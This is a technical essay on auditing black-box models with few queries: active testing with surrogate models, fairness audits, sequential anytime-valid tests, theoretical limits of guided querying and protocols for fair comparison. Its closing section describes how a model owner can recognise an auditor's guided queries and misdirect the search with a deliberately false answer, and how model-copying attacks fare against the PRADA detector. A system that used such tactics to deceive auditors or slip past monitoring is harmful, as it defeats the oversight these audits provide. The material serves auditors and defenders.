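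Berrada and colleagues don't convert these figures into labels saved, but they report the median squared error, and with random selection the squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels. On that basis, random selection would need about 1.5 times as many labels to match a 32% reduction, so active testing saves about a third of the labels. This is less than the factor of four for simple image classifiers, but here active testing requires no training.

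The surrogate could also be much smaller than the target. The 7-billion-parameter Llama worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter one, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma could serve as a surrogate for both. On MMLU, a harder test of academic knowledge, active testing still usually beat random selection, but the advantage disappeared in the hardest setting, with the larger Llama as the target and examples in its prompt.

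For an auditor with a limited query budget, the most useful result from Berrada and colleagues is that the surrogate's own uncertainty was a good enough guide for choosing inputs. The original method compares the surrogate's prediction with the target's on every input before choosing one, so testing on a pool of 10,000 sentences takes 10,000 queries even if the auditor labels only 400. Using the surrogate's uncertainty instead, the auditor queries the target only on those 400. However, all these tests estimated the logarithmic loss, which depends on the probability the target gives to the correct answer. An auditor who sees only the target's predicted labels can't compute this loss and would have to estimate accuracy instead.

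Active testing failed clearly in one case, when the larger Llama was both surrogate and target on the film reviews, because some reviews were mislabelled. Of the 45 reviews with the highest target losses, 75% had wrong labels, and active testing worked again once the researchers removed the high-loss reviews. The failure probably arose because a strong surrogate assigns nearly all its probability to the right answer for a mislabelled review, so active testing almost never samples that review. When it does, the wrong label produces a huge loss, which the review's weight multiplies further. The smaller Llama worked well as a surrogate on the same data, perhaps because its predictions were less confident.

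An auditor normally runs a test once and can't see how much the result would vary between runs. Berrada and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap to estimate the error from a single run. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size, with replacement, from the run's weighted losses and computes its average. The auditor repeats this 1,000 times and uses the variance of the averages as an estimate of the squared error.

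Each draw can depend on earlier ones, so the weighted losses aren't independent and the bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee here. Berrada and colleagues report that nominal 95% intervals around the estimated squared error contained the true value 88% of the time. With at least 100 labels, coverage was about 94% in most settings. A bootstrap can only resample what the auditor has already seen, so in the worked example with the wrong surrogate, the 37% of auditors who saw no failures in the risky tenth would also get a small bootstrap error.

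### Disparities between groups

Auditors often need to compare groups. If a lender approves 60% of the men who apply and 50% of the women, the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two rates, is ten points. Random sampling can estimate this gap, but it needs many samples. When approval rates are near 50%, an auditor needs about 4,800 applicants from each group for a margin of error of two points at 95% confidence, and four times as many to halve that margin.

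*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) reduces the number of queries by assuming that the auditor knows what type of model the lender uses, such as a linear classifier. The *version space* is the set of models of that type that agree with every answer so far. The auditor can calculate each model's disparity from unlabelled data about applicants, without querying the lender. If the largest and smallest disparities are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of the true disparity and the audit can stop. Otherwise, the auditor queries an applicant for whom models in the version space with different disparities give different answers.

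In the earlier example of a lender with a hidden credit-score threshold, suppose that two groups have the same distribution of scores above 0.6 but not below it. If the lender rejects an applicant with a score of 0.6, the threshold must be higher. Every threshold above 0.6 approves equal shares of both groups, so this one query is enough to show that the disparity is zero, although someone copying the model would still have to find the threshold.

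The best deterministic strategy minimises the number of queries needed in the worst case. For a version space V, that number is

Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V after the answer y to x),

or zero if the disparities in V are already within 2ε of one another. The auditor picks the applicant x for whom even the less helpful answer leaves the least work. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method has a better worst case, but the calculation branches at every possible query and is impractical for realistic models. They also give a randomised algorithm that is practical if the auditor can efficiently solve certain learning problems for the model type, and its query count is close to the optimum.

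The comparisons in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) use a simpler implementation of this idea. It searches for one consistent linear model with a high disparity and one with a low disparity, then queries a point where they disagree. It handles only two groups, so it could not be used on a credit dataset that combines sex and marital status into four. Another drawback, noted in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024), is that Yan and Zhang's methods reconstruct an approximate model before calculating the disparity.

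A version-space audit also protects against a company that changes its model afterward. Suppose a group has 20,000 applicants, the auditor queries a random 10,000, and the company's type of model is flexible enough to give any combination of answers. The estimate will be accurate at the time of the audit. But the company could later reverse its decisions on the other 10,000 applicants, moving the group's approval rate by up to 50 points, without contradicting any audit answer. A version-space audit rules this out because its estimate is accurate for every model that fits the answers.

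That guarantee requires more queries as models become more flexible. In the same example, the model could still accept or reject any applicant the auditor hasn't queried. To guarantee that the disparity stays within one point after any later change, the auditor would have to query 98% of the group, nearly twice as many applicants as in the random sample. Neural networks can fit almost any set of answers, so a strict version-space audit would save few queries on them.

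### Auditing a language model for bias

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, adapted the idea to neural networks that return scores. They measured disparity as the difference in AUC between two groups, such as comments about white people and comments about Black people. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For a hate-speech detector, it measures how reliably toxic comments score above harmless ones.

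Their method, BAFA, works as follows:

1. Query a few texts from each group, both positive and negative examples.
2. Train two surrogates based on BERT, each under the constraint that its scores stay within 0.01 of the target's on every text queried so far. Train one to have the largest possible disparity and the other to have the smallest.
3. Report the midpoint of the two disparities as the current estimate.
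4. Score the unqueried texts by how much the two surrogates disagree, giving extra weight to groups and labels that have had too few queries. Send the top 16 to the target and return to step 2.

They tested it on two targets with pools of about 50,000 texts. The first was a hate-speech classifier that they had biased by corrupting its training labels, giving a disparity of about 0.14. The second was GPT-4.1-mini, which had to identify professors from short biographies. Its disparity between men and women was only about 0.02 to 0.045. The table gives the number of queries needed to bring the average error over 20 runs below a set level.

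| Method | Hate speech, error 0.02 | Hate speech, error 0.05 | Biographies, error 0.02 | Biographies, error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
| Same surrogates, stratified random queries | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Stratified random queries alone | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |

Stratified sampling draws at random within each group, in proportion to its size. At the stricter level, BAFA used 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on hate speech and about 5 times fewer on the biographies. The middle row shows that the choice of queries accounts for the smaller part of the reduction. On hate speech, adding the surrogates to randomly chosen queries cut the number of queries 13-fold, and choosing the queries cut it by a further factor of about three. On the biographies, the two factors were 3.4 and 1.5. The exact ratios are uncertain because the random baseline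 varied widely, with a 95% interval of 1,268 to 7,652 queries on hate speech.

The looser target of 0.05 is a weak test on the biographies, because an auditor who reported a disparity of zero without sending any queries would have been off by at most about 0.045. BAFA initially did worse than that, with an average error of 0.098 after 100 queries, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling. By 250 queries BAFA was more accurate, with an error of 0.022 compared with 0.043.

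Hartmann and colleagues attribute the poor start to the mismatch between small BERT surrogates and GPT-4.1-mini. The mismatch also made BAFA's uncertainty estimates unreliable. On hate speech, where the target was also a version of BERT, the range between the two surrogates' estimates contained the true disparity in 95% of rounds. On the biographies, it did in only 33%, though the true value was usually within about 0.01 of the range. The guarantee in Yan and Zhang's method requires the target to be in the version space, which here contained only BERT models and so excluded GPT-4.1-mini.

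The researchers also tried a more obvious surrogate, a single BERT model fine-tuned to imitate the target. It took about 500 queries to match the hate-speech classifier's scores and 500 to 750 to reproduce its disparity. BAFA reached its stricter target after 144 queries, so waiting for this surrogate would have lost most of the audit's advantage. The researchers therefore used it only to make batches more varied in one version of the method. The two bounding surrogates can guide the audit earlier because they only have to put the texts in a useful order, not predict the target's scores accurately.

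BAFA saves queries by using more of the auditor's computing time. An audit of the biographies took about six hours on a single graphics processor and saved roughly 1,400 queries to GPT-4.1-mini. If the target is cheap to query, the computing could cost more than the queries it saves. The auditor also needs the correct label and group for every text in the pool, and obtaining them can be the most expensive part of a real audit.

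### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

All the weighted estimates above require the auditor to know the probability of each draw, which human testers usually can't state. They try a few cases, follow up whatever looks suspicious, and stop when they feel convinced, often after 10 to 50 cases. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when the decision to stop depends on the results so far. A tester who recalculates a p-value after each answer and stops as soon as it drops below 5% will eventually report a problem in a model that has none.

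*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) gives a test that remains valid under these conditions. It tests the claim that the target performs well enough on every sizeable subgroup, rather than estimating a rate. For example, the claim might be that accuracy is at least 85% on every group that makes up 5% or more of the inputs. A subgroup that falls short is called a *failure mode*.

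The test works like a series of bets against that claim. At each step the auditor chooses a subgroup, draws a random case from it and records whether the target answered correctly. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. After each answer, the auditor takes the probability of that answer if the subgroup's accuracy were some lower figure, such as 60%, divides it by the probability at 85%, and multiplies the stake by the result. With 60% as the lower figure, a correct answer multiplies the stake by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71 and a wrong one by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67.

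If the true accuracy is 85%, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 0.71 + 0.15 × 2.67 = 1, so the auditor breaks even on average. At higher accuracies, the auditor loses on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore stop and report a failure mode as soon as it does, with no more than that risk of a false alarm. This limit holds even if the auditor chooses every subgroup after studying all the earlier answers. Four wrong answers in a row are enough to reach that stake, as are eight among the first 20 answers.

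An auditor may lose most of the stake in the first few dozen bets while learning where the failures are. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues divide the stake among bets that start at different times, so some of it is left to bet after a late discovery. They also replace the fixed 60% with an estimate that changes as answers come in. The version with both features detected failures most often in their tests.

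The auditor uses a second test to decide when to give up. The hypothesis being tested is that the auditor's strategy will have found a failure mode by the mth query and will keep sampling from subgroups that fall short. If the target keeps answering correctly from then on, the auditor can reject the hypothesis and the target passes the audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this kind can do better than chance before the mth query, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still succeed. If m is 40 and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 95% against 85%, the earliest the target can pass is after 27 correct answers in a row, starting with the 40th query.

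Passing an audit shows only that the auditor didn't find a failure mode. In simulations based on 448 graduate-level science questions, Zhou and colleagues gave the target model a weakness in chemistry. Auditors who sampled evenly across subjects often passed it. Auditors detected the weakness much more often when they used a small neural network to predict where the model would fail and retrained the network after each answer. An auditor who knew the weak subgroup in advance needed only 15 to 25 cases.

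They also audited a language model that extracts information about patients' housing, substance use and other circumstances from clinical notes. Its overall agreement with human annotators was 88%, but agreement on individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The guided auditor learned to sample the less accurate categories more often, even though it wasn't told what the categories were. The correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency across categories was −0.84.

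The definition of a failure mode is broad because any set of inputs can count as a subgroup. Suppose the target always gives the same answer to the same question, and the thresholds are 85% and 5%. Whenever the overall failure rate is above 0.75%, the auditor could in theory build a failing subgroup by combining the inputs the target gets wrong with just enough inputs it gets right to reach 5% of all inputs. A positive result is therefore most useful when the auditor can also describe the subgroup in terms that matter to users, such as a subject or a type of patient.

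If the auditor writes the test cases, the results apply to the distribution of those cases. A failure mode found in them is real, but the inputs that trigger it may make up far less than 5% of what users send. A pass may mean only that the auditor's questions missed the subgroup on which the model performs poorly.

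## When guidance can and cannot beat random queries

Binary search finds a hidden threshold in about ten queries instead of 2,000 because each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. In some problems each answer rules out only one possibility, and then no rule for choosing queries can do much better than guessing.

### Failures hidden in small regions

Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), gives a simple example. A line is divided into 1,000 slices, each holding 0.1% of the inputs, and the target fails on every input in one slice and on nothing else. A query that passes rules out only its own slice, so a prober has to query about 500 slices for an even chance of finding the bad one, whatever rule they use to pick them. In general, finding a region that holds a share ε of the inputs takes on the order of 1/ε queries.

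Random sampling takes 1,000 queries on average to find the failure, and never testing the same slice twice reduces that to about 500. Guidance therefore can't cut the average by more than half, and a checklist of tested slices achieves that reduction without a surrogate model.

The theorem behind the example covers more than slices. Suppose a model h₀ has N alternatives, each of which differs from h₀ on more than a share ε of the inputs, and no two of which differ from it on the same input. Any method that guarantees an error of at most ε then needs at least N queries for some of these targets, however large the pool. Dasgupta assumes that answers are yes or no and contain no errors, and that the target belongs to the family of models the prober is considering. The family must also have a finite VC dimension (a limit to how many inputs its members can label in every possible way). If a judge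 instead returns scores, and inputs near the bad slice score slightly higher than the rest, a passing score can help locate the failure and the theorem no longer applies.

Guidance becomes useful once the prober has found the bad region. Suppose the region still holds 0.1% of the inputs but could lie anywhere on the line. Random queries hit it after about 1,000 tries. Binary search then locates each end to within 0.001% of the inputs in about eight more queries, while random sampling would need about 200,000 queries in all to reach the same precision.

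This helps explain why researchers disagree about how much such lower bounds matter. *The true sample complexity of active learning* argues that active learning does help in the limit, often exponentially, in many cases where people believed it didn't. In the example, the prober needs the first 1,000 queries at any level of precision, so they become a smaller share of the total as the prober demands more precision. But a prober who only wants to know whether a rare failure exists needs few queries beyond those 1,000.

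Other inputs can sometimes show where the rare region is. A linear classifier in two dimensions may also reject only a small slice of inputs, such as 0.1% of applicants. Dasgupta adds a second kind of input, which every such classifier splits in half. Binary search on these inputs finds the boundary's orientation, which shows where to look for the rare rejections. The total number of queries then grows only with log(1/ε). If the helpful inputs make up a share τ of the data, the prober needs a pool of about 1/τ inputs to find them, though a prober who writes queries could construct them directly. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues used the frequent failures of earlier agents to guide the search for the final agent's rare ones.

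Without such help, guided querying needs essentially as many queries as random sampling in the worst case for most model families of interest, as Hanneke and Yang (2014) note in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*. They measure a family's difficulty by its *star number*, the largest number of inputs such that, for each input, some model in the family differs from a fixed model h₀ on that input and on none of the others. The star number is two for thresholds on a line and infinite for intervals.

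### What noise changes

Suppose each answer is independently wrong with probability η. A prober searching for a threshold can send every query several times and take the majority answer. If η is 10%, the majority of seven answers is wrong only 0.27% of the time. A ten-step search then takes 70 queries, still far fewer than random sampling, and all ten majorities are right about 97% of the time.

*Revisiting Perceptron* (2017) gives a lower bound for linear classifiers with more than four features, when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and no answer has more than an η chance of being wrong. At a fixed confidence level, any active method needs on the order of at least

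d·log(1/ε)/(1 − 2η)²

queries, where d is the number of features. The noise multiplies the bound by 1.6 when η is 10%, by 6.3 when it is 30% and by 100 when it is 45%. However, the bound still grows only with log(1/ε), so noise of this kind need not remove the exponential gain.

Repeating a query is useless if the target always gives the same answer and the surrogate can't reproduce it. This happens whenever the target lies outside the surrogate's family, which is normal for neural networks. Suppose the prober has narrowed the choice to two copies that differ on a tenth of all inputs, and the target agrees with the first copy on 55% of that tenth. The first copy is then one percentage point more faithful. Picking the better copy with 95% confidence takes about 270 queries in the region where they differ. If the advantage is only half a point, it takes about 1,080. Halving the error therefore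 takes four times as many queries, whereas binary search needs only one more query to do so.

Guidance still helps here, because random sampling would put only a tenth of its queries in the region that matters and so would need about 2,700 queries. But the advantage stays at a factor of ten however much precision the prober demands.

*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) makes the same point for a general algorithm that goes through n random inputs and decides whether to query each one. The bound on the number of queries contains a term proportional to νn, where ν is the error of the best model in the family. Earlier lower bounds show that such a term is unavoidable in the worst case. If the best model is wrong on 5% of inputs, going through 100,000 inputs takes on the order of 5,000 queries, and going through 200,000 takes on the order of 10,000.

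This is a worst case over every possible pattern of errors. Hanneke and Yang prove a more hopeful result under *Tsybakov noise*, which limits how many inputs can have answers close to a coin flip. They also assume the family contains the best possible classifier. Under these assumptions, active learning needs fewer answers than random sampling for every family with a finite VC dimension, once the required error is small enough and except at extreme noise settings. Their method estimates how noisy the answers are at each input and avoids making many queries where the answers look like coin flips.

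*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that doesn't need a specific noise model. At a fixed confidence level, it uses at most on the order of log|H| times as many queries as the best algorithm, where |H| is the number of models in the family. For a million models, the logarithm is about 14. A factor of that size could cancel most of the query savings in practice, and on some problems even the best algorithm is no better than random sampling.

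### The disagreement coefficient

How many queries guidance can save depends on how many inputs the remaining candidate models still disagree on once the prober has a fairly good model. Let h* be the best model in the family, and consider all the models in the family that differ from h* on at most a share r of the inputs. Let D(r) be the share of inputs on which at least one of these models differs from h*. The *disagreement coefficient* θ is the largest value of D(r)/r over all r.

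For a threshold with evenly spread inputs, the models within r of the best one have thresholds up to r to either side. They disagree with it only in a band of width 2r, so θ is 2. For a failure interval that holds a small share w of the inputs, θ is 1/w. Replacing the interval with a tiny one anywhere else changes only about w of the answers, so every input is in dispute among the models within about w of the best one. A failure region with 0.1% of the inputs therefore has a θ of 1,000.

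To see how θ determines the number of queries, suppose the remaining models are all within r of h*. Halving r takes about d/r random inputs, where d is now the VC dimension and the calculation ignores logarithms and constants. At most a share θr of those inputs are in dispute. The prober can fill in the others without a query, because all the remaining models give the same answer. That leaves

(d/r) × θr = θd

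queries for each halving, so reaching an error of ε takes about θd·log₂(1/ε). Random sampling takes about d/ε. With ε at 0.1%, this method saves queries if θ is below about 100.

The calculation assumes error-free answers and a target inside the family. Under those conditions, *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) proves that the number of queries is logarithmic if θ is bounded. For linear classifiers with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) shows that a version of θ for smooth losses is at most (2C₁/C₀)√d, where d is the number of features and the loss function's slope lies between C₀ and C₁. With 100 features and a slope that varies by at most a factor of two, the bound is 40.

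*Activized Learning* (2011) points out that methods based on disagreement are sometimes suboptimal, so a large θ doesn't rule out useful guidance. A prober can't calculate θ for a large neural network, but a rough substitute is to train several surrogates that fit the answers about equally well and measure how often they disagree on the pool. If they disagree on 60% of it, skipping the rest would save at most 40% of the queries. Surrogates of the same design can make the same errors, though, so low disagreement may be misleading.

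### Planning a search for rare failures

Even with a perfect surrogate, it quickly becomes impractical to maximize the number of failures found by planning several queries ahead, as Garnett and colleagues do in their exact calculation. With 1,000 prompts and three queries left, there are already about four billion sequences of choices and answers to compare.

Some problems have no shortcut. A pool might contain ten prompts whose answers together reveal where a large cluster of failures is, while the answers to any nine reveal nothing. Looking one or two queries ahead gives no reason to send any of the ten. A prober who doesn't know which ten they are could check every set, but 1,000 prompts contain about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

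Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues proved in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* (2017) that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the hits that the best strategy would find. The theorem assumes the prober knows the correct probability for every input, so the difficulty is entirely in planning the queries. But this is a worst-case result, and in most of the experiments described so far, failures clustered visibly enough that a one-step rule found many more of them than random sampling did.

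### The break-even calculation

Let B be the query budget, n the number of random warm-up queries, p the base rate and L the lift of the guided queries that follow. Random sampling finds pB failures on average, and guided probing finds pn + pL(B − n). The ratio is

(n + L(B − n))/B.

With B = 2,000, n = 500 and L = 2.5, guided probing finds 2.1 times as many failures as random sampling.

Extra warm-up queries usually improve the surrogate, but they leave fewer queries for it to guide. If, for example, the lift is 1.5 after 100 warm-up queries, 2.5 after 500 and 3 after 1,000, the overall ratios are 1.5, 2.1 and 2.0.

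The formula treats L as given, but a surrogate can only learn from failures in its training data. At a base rate of 0.1%, 500 warm-up queries produce no failures in about 61% of runs. The table assumes a lift of 2.5 if the warm-up produces at least one failure and no lift otherwise.

| Base rate | Failures expected in 500 warm-up queries | Runs with none | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | almost 0% | 2.1 |
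| 1% | 5 | 0.7% | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 61% | 1.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 95% | 1.1 |

Even these ratios are optimistic at the low base rates, because most of the successful warm-ups at 0.1% contain exactly one failure. Broadwater and Broadwater's classifier had 84 failing prompts to learn from when it reached a lift of 1.87 on Gemma. Collecting 84 failures at a base rate of 0.1% would take about 84,000 random queries. A larger surrogate can't make up for a lack of failures, but graded scores or results from other models can.

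A bad surrogate can also do worse than chance. If L is 0.5, the prober finds only 63% as many failures as random sampling would with the same budget. The prober can limit this loss by comparing the hit rate of the guided queries with that of the warm-up and returning to random sampling if the guided rate is lower. At low base rates, this comparison takes thousands of queries.

### When guidance costs time

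If a guided query uses c times the resources of a random one, including computation, it has to be c times as productive to be as efficient. With L = 2.5 and c = 2, the ratio in the example falls from 2.1 to 1.2. At c = 2.5, guidance no longer has an advantage.

*A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) studies this trade-off for ordinary programs. It divides the inputs into k regions, where all inputs in a region either pass or reveal the same error. The systematic tester knows the regions and tests each one exactly once, in random order, taking c units of time per test. The random tester takes one unit per test and may test the same region many times. Both get deterministic results, and neither knows in advance which regions contain errors.

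One goal is to test regions that together hold a share x of the inputs. If all regions are the same size, random testing covers about 1 − e^(−t/k) of the inputs in time t, and systematic testing covers t/(ck). They reach x at the same time when

c = −ln(1 − x)/x.

For regions of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an approximate upper limit on time per test, relative to random testing, of 1/(ex(1 − x)), where e is about 2.718 and x is at least 63%. Above this limit, random testing should reach x sooner on average.

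| Share of inputs to cover | Break-even cost, equal regions | Limit for regions of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 37 |

If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is 90%, a systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds to beat random testing in the most favourable case, and less than 26 if the regions are equal. Systematic tests can take longer when the goal is stricter, because random testing spends more and more of its time in regions it has already covered.

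The other goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time. In one example, 15 of 1,000 equal regions contain errors, and a random test takes one unit of time while a systematic test takes two. After 800 units, random testing has found about eight errors and systematic testing six. Both have found 12 after 1,600 units. If only 100 units are available, systematic testing keeps up only if each test takes no more than 1.05 times as long as a random one, because few random tests have repeated a region by then.

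Unlike this systematic tester, learned guidance can use a surrogate to rank regions by their chance of failure, which justifies using more resources per query. But the surrogate may rank the regions wrongly, and it doesn't know them exactly, as the systematic tester does.

Böhme and Paul also propose starting with random tests and switching once the expected time to reach the next new region exceeds c. With k equal regions, the switch comes after k(1 − 1/c) of them have been reached, which is half if c is 2 and 80% if c is 5. They prove that this hybrid is at least as fast on average as either method alone, provided that c is known and constant and switching takes no time. In practice, a tester can estimate when to switch by fitting an exponential curve to the times of earlier discoveries. A prober could similarly switch away from random queries when new kinds of failure become rare.

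For language models, whether guidance beats random sampling depends mainly on how long each query and judgement takes. The fairness audit by Hartmann and colleagues used about six hours of computing to save roughly 1,400 queries, or about 15 seconds per query saved. If an automated system sends and judges a query in two seconds, random sampling finishes sooner. If a person needs a minute to judge each reply, guidance saves about 17 hours overall.

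### How comparisons go wrong

Software testers debated hidden overhead well before anyone was probing language models. *Adaptive random testing* generates several random candidates and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests, on the assumption that failing inputs cluster together. It isn't learned guidance, because it uses earlier inputs but ignores earlier answers, but its overhead has to be counted in the same way. Many papers reported that it found failures in fewer tests than random testing did.

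Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, checked the method's published results by running nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with deliberately inserted errors. They found that those results came from simulations or from programs that failed unreasonably often. Earlier papers had also mostly counted tests and ignored the time spent computing distances.

*Adaptive Random Testing with Qgrams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2025) recounts an experiment on a program that classified triangles and failed on about 1 in 66,000 inputs. Random testing found the error in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes, about 280,000 times as long. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of tests they needed.

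The delay comes from computing distances. With ten candidates per step, running ρ tests takes about 5ρ² distance computations. If adaptive random testing cuts the number of tests from 66,000 to 33,000, it saves 33,000 tests but adds about 5.5 billion distance computations. It therefore saves time overall only if a test takes more than 165,000 times as long as one distance computation.

Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, rejects conclusions drawn from artificially inserted errors and says his group tests only real software with programmers' real mistakes. The objection has some merit, because inserted errors may be rarer than real ones or cluster differently, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic about distances. The objection also applies to audits tested on models with a planted weakness, including Zhou and colleagues' audit.

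Biagiola and colleagues cut most of the computing time by comparing each candidate with a running summary of past tests, so the time grows in proportion to ρ instead of ρ². By the same reasoning, a test then needs to take only ten times as long as one comparison for their method to beat random testing. In a simulation with the same failure rate as the triangle program, their method needed about 6,200 tests and random testing about 64,000, but random testing was still faster, taking 3,100 seconds against 5,300. When each test took an extra 10 milliseconds, their method was faster, taking 2,500 seconds against 6,000. With a failure rate of 1%, their method needed more tests than random testing, 123 against 100.

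On six web applications, the size of their method's advantage over random testing depended on the measure. The abstract reports that the method covered four times as many unique targets (page transitions that no competing method reached) as random testing. The averages were 1.7 and 0.4 transitions per application. Average coverage was 86.4% for the better version of their method and 83.4% for random testing. On the two simplest applications, random testing had the highest coverage, though not by a significant margin. They also ranked the applications' difficulty by how many targets random testing had missed, which tends to classify applications as difficult when random testing was merely unlucky on them.

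Experiments on black-box models have similar weaknesses. Leaving the warm-up out of the budget can hide most of the queries used. If 500 random warm-up queries precede 100 guided ones with a lift of 2.5, the lift over all 600 queries is only 1.25.

A weak random baseline inflates the gain further. If 90% of the prompts in a pool could never cause the failure, removing them with a keyword filter raises the failure rate tenfold without any learning, so the baseline should draw from the filtered pool too. Shafran and colleagues note that attacks in papers on copying models differ at once in the familiar data they have, the unrelated data they use and how they choose queries, so a better copy can't be credited to any one of these.

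Random sampling may also be the wrong baseline. In the experiments by Broadwater and Broadwater and by Lee and colleagues, simple rankings of prompts came close to the learned method and sometimes beat it. Without such a ranking for comparison, readers would have credited the learned model with gains that don't require learning.

Tuning on the target uses up queries and produces false gains. Suppose a prober tries 20 settings of a useless method, each with 2,000 queries, for a total of 40,000. At a base failure rate of 5%, random variation alone will give the best setting about 118 failures instead of 100, an apparent lift of 1.18.

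When failures are rare, a single run is weak evidence about which method is better. Suppose random sampling and a guided method that is no better than random each send 2,000 queries, with a base failure rate of 0.1%. Each will find two failures on average, but in about 32% of such comparisons the guided method will find at least twice as many as random sampling.

Replications of active learning with neural networks have found that such problems matter in practice. In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of method under identical conditions and found inconsistent gains over random sampling. With strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, the random baseline also improved, and the gains over it were marginal or absent.

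Counting near-duplicates separately favours any method that searches near the failures it has already found. Böhme and Paul avoid this by defining all inputs that reveal the same error as one discovery. With language models, someone has to decide which failures share a cause, and a clustering program can only approximate that decision.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Choose the goal, the budget and the unit of success before the first query. For a failure search, the unit could be distinct failures, with the rule for merging duplicates also fixed in advance.
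2. Give every method the same pool, target version and judge, so that only the choice of queries differs. To test a trained query writer, compare it with the same writer before training. To test the choice of examples, show the writer random ones instead.
3. Include random sampling without repeats, a set chosen for coverage, and the best simple heuristic that needs no training.
4. Tune all the methods on other targets, with the same effort for each, and then keep the settings fixed. If tuning on the target is unavoidable, count those queries.
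5. Charge warm-up queries, judging, computing and the cost of data from other models to the method that uses them. Plot the number of distinct failures against total cost, since methods can change places as the budget grows.
6. Repeat each method with new random seeds and report the spread. At a base rate of 5% and 2,000 queries per run, 20 runs per method are enough to detect a lift of 1.1. At 0.1%, 20 runs can barely detect a lift of 1.5. Guided runs often vary more than these calculations assume, so the true number may be higher.
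7. If repeated runs are too expensive, query the whole pool once, store several replies to each prompt and replay every search on the stored replies. A pool of 10,000 prompts with five replies each takes 50,000 queries, compared with 80,000 for 20 live runs of two methods, and allows any number of further comparisons. This doesn't work for methods that write new queries.
8. Have people check a random sample of hits from every method without knowing which method found them. Check some passes as well, because a judge that misses one kind of failure can favour the method that looks elsewhere.
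9. Report the base rate, the pool size and the number of failures in the warm-up, including for runs in which guidance lost. Without these figures, another prober can't tell whether the result applies to a target that fails a hundred times less often.

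## How model owners detect or mislead guided queries

A guided query depends on earlier answers, which the target model's owner supplies, and the owner can see every query. In a binary search for a lender's hidden threshold, the queries might be 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, with each step half as long as the one before. Random queries would almost never follow that pattern, so the owner could recognise the search from a few logged queries.

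The owner can also misdirect the search with one false answer. Suppose the true threshold is 0.3 and the target wrongly rejects the first query, at 0.5. The search moves up to 0.75 and never goes below 0.5. Even if every later answer is correct, after ten queries the prober will place the threshold within about 0.001 of 0.5. With random queries, the same false answer would be a single rejection with approvals on both sides, so the prober could discard it.

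### Distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, built an automatic detector for attacks that copy image classifiers. Many of these attacks create new queries by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount, so the same few distances keep recurring. Distances between ordinary queries roughly follow a bell curve. The detector checks each client's queries as follows:

1. For each new query, find the distance d to the most similar earlier query that received the same label. To save time, the detector compares the query with only some of the earlier ones.
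2. Once there are more than 100 distances, drop any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Compute the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, W = (Σ aᵢd₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)². Here d₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order, d̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a sorted normal sample. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve.
4. Raise an alarm if W falls below a threshold δ.

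The detector responded more to guidance than to the number of queries. One attack sent 5,000 random queries without triggering it, then began searching for points near the copy's decision boundary. The detector caught this search after 20 queries on a traffic-sign classifier and after 560 on a classifier of handwritten digits. Two other attacks on the digit classifier started with 100 real images and then altered them. The detector caught these attacks 20 to 40 queries after they began sending altered images.

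On digits, a threshold of 0.96 caught all three attacks with no false alarms. On traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 also gave no false alarms but missed one of the four attacks. Raising it to 0.94 caught all four, with false alarms in 0.1% of blocks of 50 ordinary queries. At that rate, a client who sends 6,000 ordinary queries (120 blocks) has an 11% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if alarms are independent.

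The 0.1% figure also excludes one group of simulated users, cars that photograph the same sign repeatedly as they approach it. These cars caused many false alarms at that threshold. Photographs of the same sign are close together and those of different signs are far apart, so the distances between photographs don't follow a bell curve.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) extended the use of query histories to detecting searches for adversarial examples, noting that detectors judging each query separately had performed poorly. According to Zhao and colleagues, PRADA and a later detector called SEAT work well against large numbers of structured queries but less well against queries that resemble ordinary use. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) tested PRADA against an attack that used 500 queries to copy GPT-4.1's medical knowledge, and PRADA lowered the copy's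 fidelity only from 62.3% to 61.8%.

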